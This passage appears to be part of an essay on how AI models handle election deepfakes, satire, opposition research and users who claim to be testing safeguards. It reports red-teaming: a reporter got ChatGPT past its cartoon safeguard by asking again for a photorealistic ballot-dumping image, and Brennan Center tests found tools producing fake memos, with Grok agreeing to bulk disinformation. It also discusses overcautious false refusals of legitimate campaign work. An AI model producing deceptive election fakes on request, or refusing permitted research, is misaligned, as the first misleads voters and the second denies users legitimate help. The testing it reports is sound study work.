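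In March, Kohls's lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the parody label was in the video's title but not in the video itself. The lawyers have an unusual incentive to make this argument, because Kohls can challenge the law only if it threatens him. But their point matters for any rule that relies on labels, because the original title doesn't come with a video when someone downloads it and uploads it again.

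Musk's company X has sued Minnesota separately over its deepfake law. The judge rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides the law (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). In December 2025 she also declined to rule in X's favour because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*). In September 2026 Minnesota was seeking to have an amended version of the suit dismissed (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). By then, neither case had produced a ruling on free speech.

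### One video under four rules

Since 2019, Section 255.004 of the Texas Election Code has made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Its definition of a deepfake covers only videos made "with the intent to deceive". OpenAI supports a bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1213* (2025), which is still in committee and covers only people who knowingly distribute deceptive AI content. The bill applies to federal election activity and to material meant to influence an election or raise money, according to The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. Satire and parody would remain lawful, according to ModernAction's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*.

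| Provision | State of mind about the fabrication | Required aim | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Knowledge or recklessness | None | Exempt only with the prescribed label |
| Minnesota, 2023 text | Knowledge or something close to negligence | To injure a candidate or influence an election | Outside the law if clearly labelled |
| Texas, 2019 law | Covered by the required aim | To deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence an election | Outside the law if not made to deceive |
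| S. 1213 (a bill) | Knowledge | In some cases, to influence an election or raise money | Exempt |

Suppose five people post the Harris video without its label. The comedian who made it wants laughs and hopes Harris loses. A fan knows it is fake and has noticed people in the replies taking it seriously, but reposts it anyway. A third person suspects the voice isn't real but doesn't check. A fourth believes it is Harris. The fifth, an operative, presents it as a leaked recording to fool voters.

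A rule against knowingly sharing fabricated material covers the comedian, the fan and the operative, although only the operative intends to deceive. If recklessness is enough, the rule also covers the person who didn't check. Neither version covers the sincere believer, but Minnesota's 2023 text might if he should have known the material was fabricated and wanted to affect the election.

A test for intent to deceive therefore protects the comedian best, but it doesn't cover the fan, who knows that the video is misleading people and shares it for other reasons. A test for intent to influence the election hardly distinguishes satirists from deceivers, because the comedian and the operative both want Harris to lose, and most political satirists want something similar.

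The legal terms would work better if they applied to the audience's mistake rather than the fabrication. A person would then be responsible if they knew viewers would be deceived or were reckless about it. This would cover the operative and probably the fan. It would cover the comedian only if he had good reason to expect people to miss the joke. None of the four provisions clearly takes this approach.

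### Why satire is hard for an assistant

A user might ask an assistant for a realistic photograph of Dana Reyes, a candidate for county treasurer, feeding receipts into an office shredder at night, which he plans to caption "Reyes balances the books". He already knows that Reyes never shredded anything, so the assistant has no false belief to correct, as it would if he had the election date wrong. An operative trying to frame Reyes would also know the scene was false, so the user's knowledge doesn't show that he intends satire.

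The picture is harmless only if people see the joke. The user's regular followers may know his humour, but a stranger who has heard rumours about missing county money may take the picture as proof. The assistant and the user both have to guess how unknown readers will react. The user may guess wrong without meaning to deceive anyone, which would make him negligent at worst.

The picture can also lose its caption, as Kohls's video lost its label when Musk shared it. Reading the first user's intent perfectly would not protect Reyes then, so an assistant should also consider how the picture would look to a stranger who saw it uncaptioned, to whom the shredder scene would look like evidence of a crime.

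The assistant can often keep satire recognisable by putting the joke inside the picture. If the picture shows Reyes feeding the receipts to a goat in a treasurer's visor, even a cropped copy is obviously absurd. This doesn't suit every satirist, since deadpan humour works by withholding such clues. Written parody is usually easier, because a spoof speech can exaggerate plainly in every paragraph. But a spoof press release in the county's exact format is more like the photograph, because readers could mistake it for a real one.

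The assistant should not ask whether the user wants to hurt Reyes. The user probably does, and *Hustler* explains why a hostile motive is a poor reason to suppress satire. The user shouldn't have to be fair or funny either. Requiring good taste would repeat the problem Rehnquist saw with "outrageous", and the assistant might well find jokes about one party more tasteful than jokes about the other.

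### How common satire is

Satire was the most common type of political deepfake in 2024 in a database built by researchers at Purdue University, followed by deepfakes intended to harm someone's reputation and then by entertainment, according to Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers, said deepfakes criticising candidates mostly extended familiar political narratives, such as Harris as a communist or Donald Trump as a fascist.

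This finding is a reason not to assume that a request for a fake picture of a politician is malicious. But assistants can't use it as a base rate, because the database records deepfakes that people made and somebody noticed, not requests, and it misses operatives whose fakes go undetected. Its categories also describe why people created the deepfakes, which can differ from how viewers understood them. The Harris video, for example, began as satire but reached many people as something else.

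Campaigns have since used AI more openly in their own ads. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in the 2026 election cycle, most of which did not disclose the material's origin to voters. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) describes ads with defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The board game is plainly a caricature, but a realistic picture of a candidate at an expensive restaurant could pass for a photograph. Satire may well make up a smaller share of political deepfakes now than in 2024.

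### OpenAI's cartoons

In October 2026, OpenAI switched to cartoons for images that show election interference or may discourage voting. OpenAI said the change makes people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary. The assistant doesn't have to infer the user's intent under this approach, because satirists and operatives trying to mislead voters get the same cartoon, which is much less useful to the operatives.

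In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Gizmodo with one prompt. He requested a realistic security-camera image of someone emptying a backpack full of ballots into a bin outside a polling place in Duluth, Minnesota. Gemini refused. ChatGPT produced a cartoon, but made it photorealistic when Pearl asked. The result looked somewhat staged, but it was plausible enough that Pearl added a watermark before publishing it.

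A CNET reporter asked ChatGPT for a picture of immigration agents at a polling place and received a cartoon. ChatGPT refused the reporter's follow-up request for a realistic version, unlike Pearl's. Two attempts with different scenes don't show how often the safeguard fails, but Pearl's shows that a user can sometimes get past it by asking again. OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, had told CNET that the aim was to add "another layer of friction", but Pearl thought this protection was rather weak.

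NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tested cases. The percentage measures how often the generator complied, not how many viewers would believe the images. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement, because a fake photograph of a candidate at an expensive dinner neither shows election interference nor discourages voting.

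The result does suggest that OpenAI's safeguard covers too little. A fake photograph of Reyes taking a bribe could mislead as many voters as a picture of someone dumping ballots, and OpenAI's reason for drawing cartoons applies equally to both. But a rate of 0% would be the wrong target for all pictures of candidates, since satirists probably couldn't get any.

### Labels, cartoons and refusals

A label damages satire least when it is outside the joke, as in the title of Kohls's video, but a deceiver can also remove it most easily there. A label across the middle of a picture is harder to remove but does more damage to the joke. A small "parody" in one corner is a reasonable compromise for many pictures, although anyone can crop it out. Mendez objected to the government forcing people to speak, which doesn't prevent a company from adding labels, but a company's label can spoil a joke just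 as thoroughly as one the state requires.

OpenAI's images also carry an invisible SynthID watermark, which can survive a screenshot, and C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from. The company is previewing a public tool that checks for both. These marks don't interfere with the satire, and they would help a journalist check whether the shredder picture was real. They would do little for a voter who scrolled past it, and they show only that OpenAI's tools made the image, not whether it was a joke.

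Cartoons work best against someone who wants to present a picture as proof. They suit satirists who exaggerate, but not those who imitate a realistic format, as Hustler's parody did with a real series of liquor advertisements and Kohls's did with a campaign video. A cartoon containing false voting instructions, such as a smiling ballot box with the wrong election date, could mislead voters as easily as a photograph could, and OpenAI's bans on interference and demobilisation still apply to it. For audio, the nearest equivalent is probably an impression so exaggerated that nobody would mistake it for the candidate.

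Refusing to make a political deepfake denies a satirist the image but may not stop someone who intends to deceive, because they can try another company's generator. That generator may comply, since Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, found real safety improvements at only one of six companies. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta said that their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of presidential and vice-presidential candidates. If satire was as common among those requests as it is in the Purdue database, a large share of the rejections were false refusals, but nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

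An assistant can combine these methods depending on what the picture would seem to prove. It should make a realistic picture of Reyes riding a giant calculator into battle, because nobody will mistake it for news. For the shredder scene, it should offer the goat or a cartoon. If the user then asks for a realistic shredder, that is weak evidence that he wants to deceive people, because deadpan satirists want realism too. The assistant can still decline the realistic version because of how it would look without his caption.

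## Opposition research on a candidate

Campaigns attack rivals over things they really did more often than over invented acts like Dana Reyes's in the shredder picture. They find out what a rival did through opposition research, which means gathering the rival's record and statements to use against them. A researcher who works for Reyes's opponent wants her to lose and will usually say so. An assistant doesn't have to guess at that part of his intent, but knowing it helps little in deciding whether to do the work.

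### How campaigns and journalists do it

Opposition researchers mostly read roll-call votes, court files, property records, donation records, old interviews and social media posts, looking for contradictions, unpaid debts and conflicts of interest. Some campaigns also send "trackers" to film a rival's public appearances. In 1984 the Republican National Committee set up a research group with a budget of $1.1 million. Its staff built a database of votes, speeches and press cuttings on eight Democratic presidential candidates and used it to track their inconsistencies.

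Journalists use the same records, sometimes after a campaign has told them where to look. A reporter is expected to ask the candidate for her side and to print facts that favour her, while a campaign can include only damaging facts. Campaigns also investigate their own candidates to learn what the other side will find. The resulting file can look just like an opponent's, so its contents don't show whether the author wanted to defeat the candidate or protect her.

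AI speeds up this work. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), which drew on 20 interviews with consultants, technology vendors and others around the 2024 election, cites earlier research suggesting that campaigns already used generative AI to speed up data analysis. It also notes that most misuse in 2024 did not come from campaigns. Companies now sell tools built for opposition research. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* mentions RivalMind AI, which automates candidate dossiers. Campaigns & Elections' *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research* describes Civly, whose founder, Dan Barkhuff, previously started an anti-Trump political committee. Civly's managers say it can compile property records, criminal records, campaign finance data and social media histories much faster than a person could. It can also detect a rival's new post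 on X and draft an attack ad script within minutes.

In January 2026, American Bridge 21st Century (2026), a Democratic group, opened its research on 37 Republican candidates to the public. An AI agent searches the files and returns a summary with links to the original sources, and users can connect the files to their own chatbots. The group says that ordinary chatbots "hallucinate, misunderstand context" and are not built for opposition research. People make mistakes too, and the group's announcement lists Michael Whatley, who ran for the Senate in North Carolina, under South Carolina, and Derek Dooley, who ran in Georgia, under Tennessee.

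Political groups have also begun trying to influence what chatbots tell voters about candidates, though American Bridge's president, Pat Dennis, told the news outlet NOTUS that "nobody has written that playbook yet". An assistant answering a neutral question about a candidate may therefore draw on research her opponents compiled. Even if that research is accurate, the voter should know who compiled it.

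### Why a wish to harm the candidate is a poor test

The US Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president with intent to defame them or bring them into contempt. Defendants could avoid conviction by proving that their statements were true. James Madison still objected that nobody could punish the intent to bring officials into disrepute "without striking at the right of freely discussing public characters and measures". He added that elections depend on voters being able to compare the candidates' merits and faults. Thomas Jefferson later pardoned the people convicted under the act.

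A researcher may intend for Reyes to lose, but intending a result is blameworthy only if the result is wrong. If Reyes loses because voters learn how she voted, nobody has wronged her. An assistant that refused to help anyone who meant to hurt a candidate would have to refuse most campaign work. It would also miss harm done by people who like her, such as a supporter who invents a military record for her or an admirer who posts her home address so people can send flowers.

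One thing that makes opposition research wrong is fabrication, which can be mixed with accurate material. The Slop, a news aggregator, describes an AI-generated video of Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appearing to read his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, but the video added admiring comments that he never made, such as "Oh, this one is so touching". The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small, faint type. A viewer who recognised the posts might reasonably assume that the comments were real too.

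Stolen material and private facts about a candidate's family can be true, but taking or spreading them still wrongs someone. True information can also be used to intimidate. A page about an old lawsuit is acceptable in a leaflet, but mailing it to Reyes with a demand that she withdraw is a threat. If a foreign government secretly pays for an accurate file and releases it through an invented residents' group, it deceives voters about who is trying to influence them. An assistant can recognize some of these wrongs from the request itself, but it usually can't tell who is paying.

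### What the libel standard offers an assistant

The American rule on damaging claims about officials comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over an advertisement in the *Times* that supported the civil rights movement. Its errors included saying that police had "ringed" a college campus, when they had only deployed near it, and that Martin Luther King had been arrested seven times rather than four. The Court threw out the award, holding that an official can't recover damages for a falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

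The actual malice rule protects a newspaper that believes what it prints about an official but not one that knowingly prints a lie, whether or not it bears him ill will. The Court also wrote that criticism of official conduct does not lose its protection "merely because it is effective criticism".

The *Times* had stories in its own files that would have exposed the errors, but its staff did not check them. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this negligence at most. It went further in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). A candidate in Louisiana had read on television a union member's sworn claim that money had passed between a union boss and a deputy sheriff. The accusation against the deputy was false, and the candidate had not checked it with others at the union who might have known. The Court held that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself. To be reckless, the speaker must have had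 "serious doubts" about whether the claim was true. But he can't simply swear that he believed it. A jury is unlikely to accept this if he invented the story, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or had obvious reasons to distrust his informant.

Justice Abe Fortas dissented. He thought the candidate had a duty to check the claim, and would have protected him if he had checked in good faith and still been wrong. The majority acknowledged the complaint that its test rewards ignorance, but feared that a stricter test would make people censor themselves.

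Following *Sullivan*, an assistant should ask whether the claim is true and what supports it. It can often investigate this, unlike the user's motive. It should take its standard of care from Fortas and check the claim. The majority excused unchecked claims because critics who might owe $500,000 for a mistake may keep quiet even when they are right. That reason is much weaker for an assistant, since spending a few seconds looking for a source won't ruin anyone.

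Suppose a user wants a paragraph on the fraud conviction of a candidate named Dana Reyes. The assistant searches the county's court index and finds a Dana Reyes convicted in 2009, with a different middle name and a birth date nineteen years before the candidate's. It should tell the user that this is probably another woman and leave the conviction out. If the only source for the conviction were an anonymous blog, the assistant could help look for a case number but should not put the accusation in a leaflet. If it found a lawsuit against the right Reyes, the paragraph should say who sued her, what they alleged and how the case ended.

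Attribution isn't always enough. The Louisiana candidate wrongly believed he wasn't responsible for the accusation because he was quoting someone else. "A former employee says Reyes took bribes" still suggests to every reader that Reyes may have taken bribes. The assistant's own statements also need checking, because a model can invent a vote or a court case. A user who published the invention in good faith would be negligent at worst, but it would harm Reyes as much as a deliberate lie.

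Investigations begin with unverified claims, so an assistant that insisted on proof at that stage would be useless when help matters most. When a user brings a rumour that Reyes hid a debt, the assistant can suggest which records would confirm or disprove it, draft questions for her and list innocent explanations. It only needs to find good support before it presents the rumour to voters as fact.

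### What the company rules allow

OpenAI allows campaigns to do internal work such as a staff memo on Reyes's public record. Its usage policies ban defamation, harassment and intimidation. They also forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without their authorisation. Council votes are neither private nor sensitive, so the privacy rule doesn't restrict most opposition research.

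OpenAI has another rule that is harder to apply, which prohibits using its services to judge or categorise people by their social behaviour, character traits or biometric data. Its help page for campaigns repeats the rule. An opposition file evaluates an individual, and a chapter on Reyes's temper would concern a personal trait. OpenAI's examples, which include social scoring and inferring sensitive attributes, suggest that it has other practices in mind, but the rule contains no exception for candidates.

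The October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, distinguished public figures from other people. Models were to provide facts about public figures that were generally public and unlikely to cause harm if disclosed. In its example, a model gives a user the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. The model offers to help him reach her through official channels if he explains why he wants to contact her, but it won't give him the private number whatever his reason. Models were also to withhold private information "even if the information is available somewhere online", and to cite sources for personal data where possible.

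Anthropic prohibits collecting or misusing private information such as non-public contact details and health data. It restricts combining several sources into a profile for sale or disclosure only when the profile serves another prohibited use. Its rule on dossiers also depends on purpose, barring users from compiling one "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target", with doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) as the example.

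Read literally, "cause harm to the target" covers every opposition file, because whoever compiles one wants the target to lose. The same section forbids monitoring a person's online activities without consent, which would cover a campaign using Claude to watch Reyes's public posts for mistakes. The section exempts journalism that doesn't serve the prohibited purposes, but doesn't mention campaign research. Anthropic very probably doesn't intend to ban such research, since it dropped its general ban on campaign content partly to allow political research. The rule would be clearer if it referred to harm to a person's safety or private life. Under the current wording, a cautious assistant could refuse to summarize Reyes's housing votes because the user openly said they wanted Reyes to lose.

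### The stolen file on J. D. Vance

In 2024, hackers working for Iran stole documents from Donald Trump's presidential campaign. That July, someone using the name "Robert" began sending them to Politico. They included a 271-page file on J. D. Vance, which the campaign had compiled while considering him as Trump's running mate. Most of the file came from public sources, and it listed Vance's past criticisms of Trump as potential vulnerabilities. When Politico asked how he had obtained the documents, Robert replied, "I suggest you don't be curious about where I got them from."

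The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* also received material, and all three outlets reported on the leak without publishing the file. The hackers also emailed excerpts from stolen campaign material to people associated with Joe Biden's campaign, and US agencies said they had no information that any recipients replied. In September the journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file in his newsletter. X suspended his account, saying the document exposed Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number.

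Klippenstein argued for publishing the file because it was genuine and concerned a man who might become vice-president, and because the press shouldn't withhold news to help the government fight foreign influence. He could also point to 2016, when American newspapers reported extensively on Democratic emails that Russian intelligence had stolen. Refusing to publish the next leak, when it embarrassed the other party, looked inconsistent. He also has some legal support. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had taken no part in recording it.

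One argument against publishing stolen files is that if they reliably become news, foreign governments have a good reason to steal more. The thief also chooses what to release, so the overall picture can be misleading even if every document is authentic. One forged page among 271 real ones would also be hard to spot. Politico's narrower explanation was that its editors thought the origin of the documents was more newsworthy than their contents. This was a sensible judgement about a file made mostly of old public statements, but it wouldn't settle what to do with a stolen email that proved a candidate had taken a bribe.

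An assistant can avoid much of the problem with the stolen Vance dossier because the useful parts are available elsewhere, and the stolen copy adds almost nothing to them. If a user asks what Vance used to say about Trump, the assistant can quote the original interviews and leave out the addresses in the dossier.

Intent is harder to judge when a user uploads private emails that nobody has published. The 2025 Model Spec generally allowed models to summarise or translate text a user had supplied, because the user already had it, and told them to assume the user had the right to share it. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary document but not for one the user says came from a hacker. A reporter and a campaign aide could both upload such emails, and the assistant can't verify which of them is writing, but it can judge the task requested. It should help test whether the emails are genuine,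 weigh their public importance and remove private details. It should decline to turn them into attack lines, find a way into more accounts or disguise where the emails came from. Once news outlets have verified and published something important from the emails, the assistant can discuss it and say that it was stolen.

A drawback of this compromise is that the assistant might refuse to help a campaign tell voters about true and important evidence that no newspaper will publish. But the campaign can still publish it without the assistant, and if assistants were generally willing to search hacked email, every candidate's inbox would be more valuable to thieves.

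### One request in five steps

Suppose Reyes spent eight years on the city council before running for county treasurer. A user tells the assistant that he works for her opponent and wants to "finish her off" politically. He then makes five requests.

The user first asks the assistant to summarise Reyes's votes on housing. The assistant should do so, with dates and links to the minutes, and should mention that she opposed one rent bill because she wanted a stricter version. The user may prefer to leave out her reason, but Reyes will bring it up if his candidate attacks her over the vote.

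Next he asks for her donors and any lawsuits against her. The assistant still helps, but it has to take more care not to confuse people who share a name, and it can leave out the home addresses that often appear in donation records. It finds that a developer gave Reyes $4,000 two months before she voted for his building project.

If the user then asks the assistant to write that the developer bought Reyes's vote, the assistant should not state that she took a bribe. The records show a donation and a vote but no bargain, and the developer may have supported her because she already favoured building. The user is inferring intent, and the *Sullivan* opinion quotes an earlier judge's remark that errors about "a man's mental states and processes" are inevitable. The assistant can still write a sharp paragraph that gives both facts and asks Reyes to explain them.

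Then he says a friend has got into her private email, and he asks the assistant to pick out the worst lines. The assistant should decline, even if every line is authentic, because the friend stole the messages. It can offer to draft a public-records request for her emails about council business, which may produce the same evidence lawfully.

Finally, he asks where her children go to school. The assistant should refuse, whatever reason he gives. The children aren't candidates, the name of their school wouldn't show how Reyes would manage county money, and someone who wanted to frighten her could use it immediately. He might answer that she campaigns for public schools while paying for a private one. That would be a fair point about hypocrisy, but he can make it by asking her publicly or quoting what she has already said, without locating the children.

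The last two requests should affect how the assistant reads later ones. If the user next asks what time Reyes usually leaves her office, the assistant has good reason to refuse. If he asks about her housing votes again, the assistant should still help, because even a user with bad intentions can do little with them except tell voters how she voted.

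## People who say they are testing

On 21 January 2024, thousands of likely Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a phone call from what sounded like Joe Biden, discouraging them from voting in the state's presidential primary two days later. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, later said he had wanted to warn the public about AI. Users give assistants similar explanations when they say they need a fake notice or recording to test a safeguard or train staff. Kramer's case suggests that even a true explanation may not be a good enough reason to help.

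### The New Hampshire robocall

The fullest public account of Kramer's calls is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services. Kramer wrote the script and paid a street magician $150 to use commercial software to produce it in an imitation of Biden's voice. The fake Biden told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This was false voting information, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. A calling company placed 9,581 calls for Kramer. The caller ID showed the mobile number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot. Confused voters began calling that number the same evening.

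The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it because his conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. The law it applied prohibits knowingly displaying misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The fine was therefore for displaying someone else's phone number, although the FCC treated the cloned voice and the script as evidence of his intent.

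New Hampshire also charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, he testified that the call was to be his "one good deed this year", according to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary, which they called a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in the primary. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count, but the jurors could have accepted his lawyers' arguments without believing him about his motive.

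In a civil suit over the same calls, a federal magistrate judge concluded that Kramer had acted knowingly and wilfully. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each of three voters who had sued alongside the League of Women Voters, and a district judge approved it that November. The acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims arose under different statutes and required less proof. But Kramer never appeared to defend himself, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and did not test his account of his motive.

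### A sincere warning can still mislead voters

Some evidence supports Kramer's account. He told investigators that he picked the former party chair's number partly because its owner had contacts in the media and "would blow it up". Someone who only wanted to keep Democrats at home would have had less reason to involve a person likely to expose the calls.

Kramer's behaviour afterwards is harder to reconcile with a public warning. The next morning he sent the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and he said nothing publicly for weeks. The magician told reporters in late February that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. He may have been waiting for the story to spread, but that doesn't explain why he wanted the emails deleted.

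Even if he was sincere, he sent the message to people he expected to vote, and chose a New Hampshire number because they would be "more likely to pick up". With nearly ten thousand calls, he could be practically certain that some listeners would take the voice for Biden's, so he knew voters would be misled, whatever he hoped to achieve. It is less clear that he knew anyone would stay home. The three voters who sued him all recognised the fake and voted. But he must at least have been aware of the risk, and he had no way to reach everyone with a correction before the polls closed. The FCC went further and found that he intended to deprive people of their votes.

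Kramer has denied that the calls suppressed turnout, noting that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024), but the margin doesn't show whether anybody stayed home. His argument that the calls had benefits is stronger. Within three weeks, the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI voices, and Kramer said the rules would never have changed without him. A harmless demonstration might well have attracted less attention.

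He compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to show its flaws and turns out to be "working for a security agency". But the tester in his example has the agency's permission. The New Hampshire voters had not agreed to take part, and nobody running the election knew about the test.

If Kramer had asked an assistant to record the script and explained his plan, the explanation should not have counted in his favor, because it would have confirmed that he meant to play an unmarked recording to real voters just before an election. The assistant could have suggested that he clone his own voice in front of reporters instead. News From The States' *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* describes an Arizona event for journalists that May, where a speaker used a few prompts to make a fake picture of a local reporter in an orange jumpsuit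 while the reporter and everyone else in the room watched.

### What the Brennan Center's tests found

Most testers don't show their fakes to the public. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, examined how popular AI tools handle election falsehoods. This was a form of red-teaming, or testing a system by making the requests a hostile user would make.

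The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar matters. They posed as people sympathetic to the claims and pressed the chatbots when they disagreed. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six kept rejecting the claims. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, another research organisation, found much the same. No model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although some gave hedged answers more often.

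Responses that rejected a conspiracy theory could still include errors. About half the responses in the Brennan Center's study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). Claude, for example, correctly explained why a single bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

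The tools did much worse with images, audio and video. Every tool the researchers tested produced some convincing false material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots refused to help prepare deceptive material in bulk, but xAI's Grok agreed. It also said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

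The results sometimes differed between versions of the same product. A slower version of ChatGPT, which works through a request before answering, declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo and offered one marked as fictional instead. A faster version would supply the memo without the mark. Users would therefore have got different answers depending on the version they used, whatever their intent.

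When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, OpenAI had closed that gap. The faster version drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons throughout the test, so OpenAI was apparently the only one of the six companies where Ahmed and Doyle found real improvement. Two other companies' tools had become more permissive. Google's Gemini no longer visibly watermarked its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused in April, though it garbled some of the text.

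These tests show what the tools can be made to produce, but they don't give a reliable failure rate. The Brennan Center got only cartoons from ChatGPT in October, while the Gizmodo reporter got a photorealistic picture from it the same month.

### When the tester hopes for a refusal

The Brennan Center's researchers deliberately made their request for a fake memo indistinguishable, to the assistant, from a propagandist's. A test in which the tester looks harmless shows little about how the assistant treats people who aren't.

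The problem is easier than it first appears, because refusing to write the memo stops a propagandist and shows a researcher that the safeguard works. An honest user usually loses something when the assistant refuses, as when a satirist can't get his picture, but this tester loses almost nothing.

A sincere tester of safeguards also has little reason to announce herself. If she says she is from the Brennan Center and the assistant gives her the memo for that reason, she learns how it treats people who make that claim. That is worth knowing, because an attacker can make the same claim, but the assistant should refuse in that test too. When a user says "I'm only checking whether you'd do this", the assistant can answer the question honestly by saying that it won't.

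Some researchers test for the opposite fault, which is refusing legitimate campaign work. They might ask for an ordinary leaflet for Dana Reyes. The assistant should write it if its company's rules allow it, as it would for a real volunteer. In both kinds of test, the assistant helps the researcher most by answering as it would if nobody were testing it.

The argument fails for people who need the fake itself. The Brennan Center's researchers also showed their pictures to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made. If every tool had refused to make the pictures, the researchers would have learned that one safeguard worked but had less material for testing another. A company that builds software to detect cloned voices also needs convincing fakes, in much larger numbers, to test its product.

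### Election offices that rehearse for deepfakes

Election offices also need the material more than the test result. In December 2023, a month before Kramer's calls, election workers from across Arizona attended a two-day exercise that opened with a deepfake video greeting from Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state. Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024) reports that the audience didn't know the video was fake until the real Fontes told them at the end.

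The exercise gave each team a fictitious county and a budget too small for all the available security measures. Participants heard AI-generated voicemails, apparently from the secretary of state's staff, telling them to keep polling places open because of nonexistent court orders. They also saw a fake post in Fontes's name warning that immigration officials would be near polling places. Staff learned to call back when a message seemed suspicious and to agree on code words in advance. Constance Hargrove, the elections director in Pima County, said she and her colleagues "began to question everything".

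On its face, the fake post about immigration officials was as harmful as Kramer's call, perhaps more so, but the organisers handled it very differently. Fontes had agreed to the deepfake of himself, according to Brennan Center slides published by the California State Senate. The audience was election staff at an official training event, no voter was deciding whether to vote, and the organisers revealed the deception before anyone went home. Officials say they destroyed the fakes afterwards to prevent misuse.

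An assistant asked for the post would know none of this unless the user explained it, and it couldn't confirm the explanation. If the assistant refuses, the trainer loses something, unlike someone testing safeguards. A label can also spoil the exercise, because a voicemail that opens with a notice that it is fake doesn't teach anyone to call back. A label is fine for training meant to show what the technology can do, such as a later Arizona session for the press. Scripps News describes a fake Fontes appearing there with a large notice saying the video was "AI-generated for educational purposes only".

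Election offices with the least help may be the most likely to turn to an ordinary chatbot. In *An Exercise in Consistency*, a presentation from the Iowa secretary of state's office, Lynch (2026) explains that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA supported free exercises from 2019 to 2024, while more recent ones run with outside partners cost money. A county clerk with two employees may not be able to pay a consultant to write a realistic emergency scenario.

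### Trusting the reason or changing the material

The simplest response to a user who says they are testing is to believe them. This is reasonable for most requests, and often the assistant could help even if the user gave no explanation. If the Marlow County clerk asks for a training scenario, with an answer key, in which staff receive a suspicious call on election morning, the assistant should write it without asking who she is, because such a scenario is of little use for fooling voters.

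Believing the stated reason is a poor policy when someone requests a finished fake. A saboteur can type "this is for staff training" as easily as the clerk can, and will do so more often once people learn that it works. The assistant can learn somewhat more by asking who will see the fake, whether the person it imitates has agreed, when the audience will learn the truth and what will happen to the file. The Arizona organisers could have answered all of these questions, while Kramer, if truthful, would have had to say that the audience was ten thousand voters. But a saboteur can easily invent answers like Arizona's, so good answers can't justify much that the assistant would otherwise refuse.

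Changing the material works better, and lets an assistant prepare most of the clerk's exercise. It can write the timeline, the decisions her staff will face and the script of the false voicemail, all set in an invented county with an invented official. If she wants her deputy's voice, she can ask the deputy to read the script aloud. Her staff will still have to decide whether to trust a familiar voice giving a strange instruction. This would not demonstrate voice cloning, but she could use a labelled example for that.

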